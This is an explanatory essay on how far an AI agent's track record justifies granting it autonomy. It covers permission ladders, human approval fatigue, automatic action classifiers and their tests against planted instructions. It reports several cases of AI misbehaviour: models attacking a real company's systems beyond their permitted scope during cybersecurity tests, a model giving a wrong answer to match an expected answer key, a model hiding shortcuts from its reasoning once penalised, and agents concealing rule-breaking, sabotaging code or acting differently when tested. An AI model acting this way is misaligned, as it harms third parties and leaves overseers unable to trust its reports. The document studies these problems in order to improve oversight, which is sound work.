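On the ALFWorld household tasks, a 50-task pilot suggested that intervening would rescue about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failures and ruin about 56% of its successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small gain, and over 202 tasks the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. The 56% is a rough estimate because the agent had so few successes.

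These rates don't apply directly to the refund staff, who replace the agent's finished decisions rather than warn it partway through a task. They do suggest letting the agent finish before anyone steps in. A shop can also run the same kind of pilot by having staff review 50 decisions whose right answers it already knows, then counting how many wrong decisions they fix and how many right ones they overturn.

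### Raising and lowering permissions

Once the shop has set a threshold, it needs rules for moving each type of claim between levels of permission. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes four levels, which an operator sets separately for each skill. A sales agent, for example, may have full freedom to assess potential customers but permission only to draft contract terms. The conditions in the last column below are invented for the refund shop.

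| Level | What the agent does | What people do | To move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Drafts a decision but never carries it out | Decide every claim | Drafts match staff on 45 of 50 claims |
| Assist | Drafts a decision and waits | Approve or reject each one | Lower end of the interval reaches 95% |
| Sampled | Acts alone | Check a random sample | The sample passes the same test for three months |
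| Full | Acts alone | Audit the records later | |

The shop might have ordinary card payments at the sampled level, gift cards at assist and damage claims at shadow. In *The Agentic Company OS*, refunds above a set amount need approval at every level, and agents can't edit the file that records their own permissions. As in Sato's proposal, a person must approve any increase in level, but software can make reductions.

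*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes similar rules as formulas. Software measures the share of outputs that people had to correct in successive windows. To be promoted, a skill needs a correction rate that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier, and then a person's recorded approval. Taken literally, the requirement to improve would block an agent that never needed correcting, because its rate can't fall below zero. A fixed limit is enough for the refund shop. The paper's small trial measured output quality and didn't test the promotion rules.

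Schachter adds a level between approval and full autonomy. The agent announces an action and carries it out after 10 to 20 minutes unless somebody cancels it. Schachter found this a bigger relief than the later step to full autonomy. He never uses this level for high-stakes actions, because a person might miss the notification.

To decide whether a particular action should interrupt the user, Schachter computes:

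value of asking = stakes × (1 − trust) × uncertainty

An email to a publisher scored 0.9 × 0.33 × 0.17, or 0.05, when the agent was new to the job, so the user had to approve it. Six months and 80 emails later, a similar one scored 0.003 and went out after a delay. The first two factors together resemble the expected loss in Chow's rule. The third factor is uncertainty, which is almost zero for an agent known from hundreds of runs to be wrong half the time. Its score is therefore also close to zero, and it could act alone under the formula. Schachter prevents this by setting separate minimum levels of trust. Full autonomy requires a trust score of at least 0.85, which may suit internal messages but is too low for a shop whose costs imply a minimum of 95%.

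Demotion rules have to allow for bad luck. Suppose the shop demotes a type of claim after three errors in 50 checked decisions. An agent that errs 2% of the time has about an 8% chance of being demoted, while one that errs 10% of the time has an 89% chance. If the shop waits for five errors, those chances fall to 0.3% and 57%. A needless demotion costs a few hundred dollars in extra reviews, which is probably less than the shop would lose by not demoting a bad agent, so the stricter rule seems better. A single severe error, such as paying the wrong customer, could justify immediate demotion.

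The share of decisions that staff check determines how long a decline goes unnoticed. If they check one in ten, the agent makes 500 decisions before they have completed 50 checks. An agent whose error rate has risen from 2% to 10% makes about 40 extra errors in that time, which cost up to $3,200. Checking one in five would halve the delay and cost the shop another $200 in reviews over the same 500 decisions.

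An agent should have to earn its autonomy again when its model is replaced. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that a changed agent shouldn't keep its old permissions just because its account is the same. The paper also sets a fixed ceiling on the authority an agent can earn, however good its record. Schachter's system gradually discounts old evidence. After a model update made one agent's emails worse, the system moved it from full autonomy back to drafts within two weeks. Two weeks of unreviewed payments could be expensive, so the refund shop would do better to move every type of claim back to assist on the day it changes the model, then collect at least 73 checked decisions for each type, at a cost of about $300. Gradual discounting is still useful for unannounced updates by the provider.

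Permissions can also leak from one agent to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent handing over part of a job pass on only the permissions that part needs. If the refund agent asks a second agent to look up a parcel, the second agent doesn't need permission to make payments.

### How many errors do people catch?

At the assist level, the agent's record consists of what staff approved and rejected. As Weber and Taneja point out, a low correction rate may therefore only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking.

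The largest experiment on this question comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which the company published on its own site on 7 August. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor that it doesn't name. The testers used the coding agent in an environment set up for the study, and approved or refused its requests. They knew that the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded the tester's answer. (The command never ran.)

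Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after answering 50 or more requests. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

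Having a person check the commands that auto mode allowed would have added very little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 it missed.

If the refund shop's staff caught only 13.6% of errors, a review would pay for itself only on claims that the agent gets wrong more than 37% of the time. Reviewing all of Agent B's decisions would cost about $1,090, more than the $800 for reviewing none. Reviewing just the 20 doubtful ones would save only about $18.

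Staff at a shop probably do better than that. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and each saw one planted command. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and the comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked. Records from ordinary use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which would be right if 97% of them were safe. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to read some requests closely, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another.

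People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

| How the assistant got permission | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
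|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People blocked 60% of unwanted actions in Yan's study and 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to read, in plain language that included the amount or the recipient. A programmer may see a long command whose effect is hard to work out. The actions also weren't equally harmful, so the two percentages don't measure the same skill.

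Yan's participants were no more careful when they received fewer approval requests. The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, but people approved 46% of them, slightly more than when they had to approve everything. Participants who set their own rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with it are less reliable. An 11-minute session is also too short to show much fatigue.

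Reports of real incidents also point to problems with the number of requests and their wording. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incidents. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to warnings that keep appearing and don't always understand the permission requests they see. For the refund shop, a request that reads "Pay $45 to this customer, whose parcel arrived 41 days ago; the limit is 30" is easier to judge than one that shows only an order number and a button.

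Eisele (2026), in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, says that how much authority to delegate should depend partly on what the reviewer knows about the task. It should also depend on how far a mistake would spread, how easily somebody could recover from it, and who else relies on the system.

A shop can measure its reviewers the same way it measures its agent. Weber and Taneja recommend planting test cases from time to time. Suppose the shop slips 20 wrong decisions into the queue, with payment disabled, and staff catch ten. Their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 70%, so the error rate above which a review is worth its cost is somewhere between 7% and 17%. This range is wide, but using it is better than assuming that staff catch everything, which would put the threshold at 5%.

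### Automatic reviewers

Auto mode sends most potentially harmful actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the design, gives less flattering figures. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls 17% an improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

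Even a 0.4% rate of false alarms is high if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. The classifier would block about five of every 1,000 actions, and four of those would be harmless. If each block sent the user a request, most requests would be false alarms, and people would soon learn to approve them. Returning the block to the agent avoids this, since after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again.

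The August page includes three further comparisons, each with limits:

- **Real sessions:** Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.
- **Synthetic attacks:** After Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.
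- **Hidden instructions:** Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried 72 attacks ten times each, using text planted in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Repeated attempts aren't independent, so the result is closer to 72 faultless runs than to 720, and the true rate for new attacks of this kind could be as high as 4%. Anthropic's latest models also resisted all but 0.09% of attempts with no checks at all, so the test shows more about the models than about auto mode.

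The programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded the next day. He accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison wants more independent confirmation of the results against hidden instructions, the danger that worries him most. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. Such limits also reduce approval requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%.

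Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats contain at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifier reviews only the actions that fixed rules and sandboxes haven't already handled. They also measure convenience more than safety, since a classifier that allowed every action would cause no interruptions. Gomes and McPeak don't say what share of harmful actions the classifier misses.

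The account of how Cursor tested its classifier is more useful to other operators. The team labelled 6,122 actions, mostly from about 12 hours of its own developers' work, and invented dangerous cases because real ones were too rare. It also ran the same case repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, the team took this as a sign that the instructions were unclear and tightened them. An automatic reviewer is a non-deterministic model, so an operator has to measure its reliability as well as the agent's.

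Some of auto mode's heaviest users still review certain work by hand. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that Anthropic presents as successful customers. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action that touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent send emails or messages without approval. All three still review actions that affect other people or are hard to undo, and let the agent do the rest alone.

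## Does a good record justify trust?

Suppose staff check 400 of the refund agent's decisions on ordinary card payments and find four errors. The lower end of the interval for its accuracy is about 97.5%, above the shop's 95% threshold, so the shop lets the agent decide these claims alone. Even if the sample is large enough and staff marked every decision correctly, the step from "it has done well" to "it may be trusted" rests on three assumptions:

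- Future claims will resemble the ones that staff checked.
- The rate of correct decisions, as staff measure it, still tracks what the shop wanted to know.
- Whatever produced the good decisions will keep producing them.

Any of these can fail without a single new error appearing in the record.

### When the test differs from the world

The record covers only the kinds of claims that staff checked. If a share s of future claims belongs to other kinds, and the agent might get all of those wrong, its error rate could be as high as:

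worst error rate = s + (1 − s) × e

If the error rate on familiar claims, e, is 1%, the worst-case error rate exceeds the shop's 5% limit once unfamiliar claims make up more than about 4% of the total. The true rate would probably be much lower, but the shop can't learn that from the record. Giving the agent more freedom can also attract new kinds of claims. Customers who find out that no person reads claims below $50 may start sending false ones.

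Tests of AI models depend on the same assumption. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, attacked its web application, and downloaded and changed user records.

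Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

A simpler test of whether Claude Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet in isolation would also have been a misleading guide to how it treated those signs during its run. Anthropic showed the tool results from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its written reasoning in only about 1% of its nearly 1,900 actions.

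Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which an automated auditor tries to provoke harmful behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't carry over directly to real use either, because nobody knows how often an agent outside the laboratory meets an impossible task with unclear permissions. The two newer models also took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly described the environment as fake. A model might behave better when it believes its surroundings are real, but it might also behave better when it recognises a test, which would make its test record too favourable.

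The incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents are therefore little help in estimating how often a refund agent will err, but they show that a test result can depend on a condition the testers wrongly believe is in place.

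### When a measure becomes a target

A measure is useful when it rises and falls with something harder to observe. Staff corrections usually fall when the refund agent makes fewer mistakes, for example. But they also fall when its mistakes become harder to notice. Suppose the shop tries three versions of the agent, one of which writes very convincing explanations, and keeps the version that staff correct least often:

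| Version | Wrong decisions | Share of those that staff notice | Correction rate | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4% | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Careful | 3% | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Persuasive | 6% | 20% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The shop would choose the persuasive version, which lets through more than three times as many errors as the careful one. This can happen without anyone intending it, because choosing by the correction rate favours anything that lowers that rate. The pattern is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

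Training can have the same effect on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model can score highly by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. When Anthropic examined the training of Mythos 5, a classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of attempts because the model had recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged attempts, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. In one case it worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6, because it expected 6 to be in the answer key. The flagged share didn't rise during training, so Anthropic found no sign that training was steadily teaching the habit.

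Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it took shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally damaged this check. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

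Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, counted by related words | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to about 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen an improvement while the model was cheating more. The shop has a similar problem with a sensor that never fires, but the model's mentions also became a less reliable signal during training.

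In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence about why shortcuts increased. Google was also analysing a small existing run that wasn't part of any production model, not an experiment designed for the purpose.

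Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That precaution may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small training experiments that penalised models for admitting to a particular kind of cheating in their final output. The admission disappeared from their reasoning too, although the penalty applied only to the output. The researchers suspect the same would happen in more realistic training.

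### Predictability and values

Knowing why an agent behaved well matters when conditions change. For example, two refund agents at a shop with a 30-day return period might both refuse every later claim. One applies whatever period the shop's policy gives, while the other has learned to refuse old claims. Their records are identical until the shop extends the period to 60 days, when the second agent starts refusing valid claims. An agent's "motive" here means whatever learned tendency produces its behaviour, which need not involve feelings or conscious aims.

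Heather Roff and David Danks draw a related distinction in *Trust but Verify* (2018), a paper on autonomous weapons. According to *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion guide for British defence projects, they separate trust based on predictability from "interpersonal" trust, which rests on understanding a system's values, beliefs and dispositions. Predictability may be enough for a simple tool that follows fixed rules in a well-defined environment, but an operator can't rely on it for a system that adapts to a changing battlefield, because that system will meet situations its record doesn't cover.

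Roff and Danks propose that operators learn how such systems make decisions, that designers make the systems transparent, and that evaluation continue after deployment. Trust metering provides only the continued evaluation. The refund agent is closer to the simple tool because it has one job, written rules and a cap on payments. If a shop let it negotiate with suppliers, the shop would have much more reason to examine the agent's goals.

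More data of the same kind can't reveal a motive if the alternatives predict the same behaviour. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has learned to decide carefully only on claims marked "for review". Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a record on the odds:

new odds = old odds × Pr(record if careful only when marked) / Pr(record if always careful)

If staff have only ever checked marked claims, both kinds of agent produce the same record, so the fraction is 1 and the chance that the agent is bad is still 1% after 1,000 correct decisions. Suppose instead that staff check unmarked claims, and that a bad agent would get half of them wrong. Each correct decision then roughly halves the odds that the agent is bad, and after seven the chance is below one in 10,000. A few checks under conditions where the two kinds of agent behave differently can therefore be stronger evidence than a thousand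 under conditions where they behave the same, but someone has to identify those conditions first.

Models have behaved badly when researchers created unusual conditions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, present case studies in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, taken from an official tutorial, that seemed to work. When a tool returned something unexpected, the model noted in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could safely refuse, then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. A count of completed tasks could have included this run as a success. Some of the instructions were unclear, so confusion may explain part of the behaviour.

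Even a full transcript may leave an agent's motive unclear. In its first account of the break-ins, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributed them largely to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

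Anthropic got clearer evidence by replaying parts of Opus 4.7's run with one condition changed at a time. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when the researchers added proof that the business was real. The rate fell to 23% with a banner saying that access wasn't permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. The model's behaviour depended much more on signs of permission than on whether the target was real. The refund shop could run a similar test by changing the return period in a few practice claims and checking whether the decisions change to match.

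### Hiding randomness or letting users control it

Non-determinism makes it even harder to work out an agent's values from its behaviour. Chien and Danks point out that actions are noisy signals of values even in a deterministic system, and randomness adds more noise. Non-determinism also weakens trust based on other people's experience, because an agent that served a friend well may behave differently for the next user.

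A developer could hide the randomness by always returning the same answer to the same request. Chien and Danks accept that this would make the system easier to predict, but users would lose variety they may want, for example in creative work. A single fixed answer can also look like the best or only one when the system might have given several others. This second objection matters more for the refund shop, which has little use for variety in its decisions. If the agent would approve a claim in six runs and refuse it in four, staff who see one fixed refusal get no warning that the answer could have been different. The shop could avoid this by showing staff how often repeated runs agreed.

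The other response is to give users a dial that sets how much variation they will accept. Chien and Danks object that a single dial applies equally to every kind of variation. In their example, a user asks an image generator for a grilled cheese sandwich. Variation in the type of bread is harmless, but variation in what counts as a sandwich could produce two slices of grilled cheese with a kitten between them. Separate dials for interpreting the request, composing the content and choosing the output would solve that problem, but most users wouldn't know how to set them. The settings could also interact unpredictably, and the need for so much tuning might make the system seem unreliable.

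These arguments show that neither response is enough, though either may still help. An engineer at the refund shop can adjust several settings that would overwhelm a customer, perhaps letting the agent vary the wording of its emails but not the steps for checking an order.

### Could somebody model the values?

Under Chien and Danks's refined definition, a system is stochastic for a particular user if its outputs vary at or above the level of detail the user cares about, or for reasons the user doesn't know. A robot that always stops working in hot weather would seem random to an owner who didn't know about the heat. This definition is useful for metering because it gives the shop a reason to measure variation in the agent's decisions, as semantic entropy does, and ignore variation in wording.

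They go further and argue that a system is trustworthy for a task if its values match the user's, however random it is. They propose checking this with "latent value modelling". A diagram traces the path from the user's goal to the request, through the developer's safety rules, standing instructions and training data, to the output. Researchers would estimate which values enter at each point. They could infer these values statistically from behaviour, or change one component, such as the training data, while holding the others constant.

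Chien and Danks admit serious difficulties. Statistical inference needs a lot of data, and the hidden variables it finds may not resemble human values. Controlled experiments on one component are unlikely to generalise to the many subjects and settings in which people use language models. The paper does not test its framework, so nobody yet knows how accurate its estimates would be.

The proposal's usefulness also depends on how broadly values are defined. If they are broad, such as fairness to customers, matching values don't guarantee good decisions, because an agent that treats customers fairly can still misread a delivery date. Chien and Danks also allow values as specific as a particular numerical answer, so "refund exactly what the policy allows" would count as a value, and checking whether the agent shares it is much the same as measuring its reliability. The proposal seems most useful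 between these extremes, for questions such as whether the agent gives more weight to the customer's account or the courier's. The shop could study such questions with practice claims in which the two accounts conflict.

### What can a record still do?

A bad record is stronger evidence than a good one. If the refund agent gets 10% of ordinary claims wrong, the shop shouldn't let it decide them alone, even if its values are good. A good record rules out that kind of failure under the conditions tested, and no description of the agent's values can do that. So a good record can be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

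*Prior to Trust* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2024) defines a weaker form of trust, which requires only evidence that the system behaves as expected, and a stronger form, which also requires an output that fits what the person already knows. In the paper's example, tests show that a program identifies wolves accurately enough, and the program then labels a Siberian husky as a wolf. Somebody who knows little about dogs accepts the answer, but a dog trainer with the same test results rejects it. Refund staff could likewise overrule an agent's decision about a customer they know well without losing confidence in its overall record.

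People often trust without a record, but that trust can still rest on evidence. Chien and Danks give the example of a patient who trusts a new doctor on the first visit because of the doctor's professional role. Training and licensing bodies have already assessed the doctor, whereas many AI systems have no comparable role. A shop that lets an untested agent make $5 refunds is accepting the risk of a small loss, not trusting the agent.

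The shop can reduce each weakness in the record but not eliminate it. To limit gaming, it can keep a held-out measure that it never uses to train, choose or adjust the agent. For example, a manager might fully investigate 50 random decisions a month, including a call to the courier. This would tend to expose the persuasive version in the earlier example, because its true error rate is twice that of the careful one. Telling them apart might still take several months. If the shop started using the manager's results to choose versions, those results would become a target for gaming too.

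Continued random sampling helps when claims change, and unmarked samples also test whether the agent behaves well only when it sees signs of a check. Reviewers should reach their own decision before they read the agent's explanation. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

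Hard limits don't depend on the record, so they protect the shop even when the record is misleading. Anthropic believes the four break-ins wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The refund agent likewise must be able to pay customers, so it can still make wrong payments below the cap.

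A limit also protects nobody if it isn't working, as the open internet connection showed. The shop can check its $50 cap by submitting a $51 test payment whenever somebody changes the payment system.

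## What have schemes for particular fields taken over?

The refund shop's scheme now has six elements: a defined task, a count of right and wrong decisions, a confidence signal, a weight for how serious each error is, a threshold for acting alone and a rule for withdrawing permission.

Schemes for particular fields share some of these elements. Nearly all define a task and count outcomes, but few set a threshold or specify when an agent should lose its permissions, so most don't determine what an agent may do.

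### Software

In *AI Harness Engineering*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) propose four levels of harness for coding agents. At level H0, the agent gets only the task and the code. H1 adds a list of tools and test commands, H2 adds notes on the project's structure and known failures, and H3 adds procedures for reproducing a bug, diagnosing it and checking the repair. Unlike the autonomy ladders, which rank what an agent may do alone, these levels rank the support it gets.

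Zhong and Zhu judge each run by both its result and the evidence it leaves. The refund examples in the table are invented.

| Label | Meaning | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous verified success | The result is right, and the agent produced the evidence for it | It pays the right amount and records the rule and delivery date it used |
| Assisted verified success | The result is right, but a person supplied an important step | Staff found the order for it |
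| Unverified success | The result seems right, but the agent produced too little evidence | It pays the right amount without checking the delivery record |
| Failed | The result is wrong or unusable | It pays the wrong amount |
| Unsafe or invalid | The agent weakened the tests, did unrelated damage or bypassed the task | It edits the delivery record so that the claim passes |

Pan and colleagues would count the third case as a failure. A separate label lets the shop see how often its agent is right without good grounds.

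Zhong and Zhu also count the times a person supplies something the harness should have provided, and divide by the number of runs. If staff often have to tell the refund agent which order a customer means, the harness probably needs a better order search. This rate is more useful for repairs than the shop's correction rate, which shows only that something went wrong. But it has the same weakness, because it also falls when staff stop helping.

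The trial used one task, run once at each of four levels. A login program reported an empty password as "Invalid credentials" instead of asking for a password, and the agent had to fix this without breaking anything else. The agent succeeded at every level, so the trial can't show whether a better harness makes success more likely.

H3 was the only level at which the agent reproduced the bug before editing, recorded a diagnosis and linked each requirement to a check. Yet H0 and H3 both counted as verified, while H1 and H2 counted as unverified. The likely reason is that the full set of tests finished at H0 but timed out at the other levels. Under the paper's own rule, H0 should count as unverified because it has no verification procedure.

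Zhong and Zhu grade the severity of the clutter an agent leaves behind, such as outdated documentation, on a scale from 0 to 3. They don't use a confidence signal or set a level of success at which people could stop reviewing the agent's work.

### Driving

Engineers rank driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* describes Waymo's driverless taxis as Level 4, meaning the car does all the driving within set conditions and nobody has to be ready to take over. The level describes how much the car may do on its own. A car that crashed often could still be Level 4, so safety has to be measured separately.

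Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Location | Million miles | Any injury, Waymo | Any injury, human | Serious injury, Waymo | Serious injury, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
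| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Waymo has driven far enough to count harms that are too rare for most tests to measure. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate over the same distance. A 95% interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end gives a rate of 0.03 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate.

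Shorter distances are less conclusive. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes, but human drivers would average only 1.9 over the same distance. Even at the human rate, there would be about a 15% chance of no serious crashes. Rarer harms cause the same problem for the whole fleet. If a harm were ten times rarer than serious injuries, human drivers would cause about six cases in 271 million miles. Waymo could cause three and still be unable to show that its cars were safer.

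The comparison also depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate, which it raises for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison doesn't apply there.

An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and reached a similar overall result. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

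The city results differ much more. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. IIHS's city figures include crashes without injuries and come from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These differences may explain much of the gap, and they show how strongly a safety figure depends on which crashes researchers count and which human rate they use for comparison.

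Counting failures without accounting for distance driven can rank companies in the wrong order. Pan and colleagues use California's records from December 2017 to November 2019 of disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode. Of four companies, Waymo had the most disengagements, with 224, and Pony AI had the fewest, with 43. But Waymo had the lowest rate, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.225 for Pony AI and 0.593 for Zoox. Disengagements are also an imperfect sign of danger, because a car can drive hazardously without anybody taking over.

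Agent operators rarely have a measure of use equivalent to mileage. Pan and colleagues suggest hours of work or tool calls, but know of no public collection of field records that links agents' failures to such a measure. Incident reports can therefore show what goes wrong but not how often.

Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by several kinds of evidence, to judge whether its system is ready. It describes its crash rates as a separate check after the fact, and they don't determine where its cars may drive. A shop could likewise use its refund record as one part of a case that also includes the $50 cap and tests of how the agent handles changed rules.

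### Power grids, robots and networks

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, survey agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks. In the systems they find most credible, the language model's output isn't final. For example, a grid agent interprets an engineer's request, but a conventional program calculates the power flows. A robot's planner proposes a movement, but a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller if the robot leaves its safe range.

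The robot's monitor can withdraw permission within milliseconds but, like the shop's cap on payments, gives no evidence for granting more.

Most research in these fields still reports how many tasks an agent completes. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a test of web agents that completed 24.3% of their tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a company policy. More than a third of the apparent successes therefore broke one. The survey proposes that every evaluation also include a standard scorecard with six measures:

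- how often the agent takes unsafe actions
- how severe its violations are
- how well it copes with rare events
- whether its explanations help people decide
- how complete its records are
- how people override it

The scorecard has no weights or pass marks. A test for drone agents in the survey shows why weights would be hard to choose. The test combines six scores, including a safety score that starts at 1 and drops by a fixed amount when the drone flies too high or enters a no-fly zone. If all six had equal weight, a drone that lost 0.3 for safety would lose only 0.05 overall. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average for this reason.

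Al-Refai and colleagues also find that the fields have no shared vocabulary for limits on autonomy. Grid engineers distinguish between advice, actions that an operator approves, and direct control. Roboticists limit the commands that can reach a motor, while network engineers check a plain-language request against policy before it changes any settings. The survey suggests placing these limits on a spectrum from human command to full autonomy. That would make them easier to describe, but the spectrum would be another ordinal scale, so two systems at the same position could carry very different risks.

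### Teams of agents

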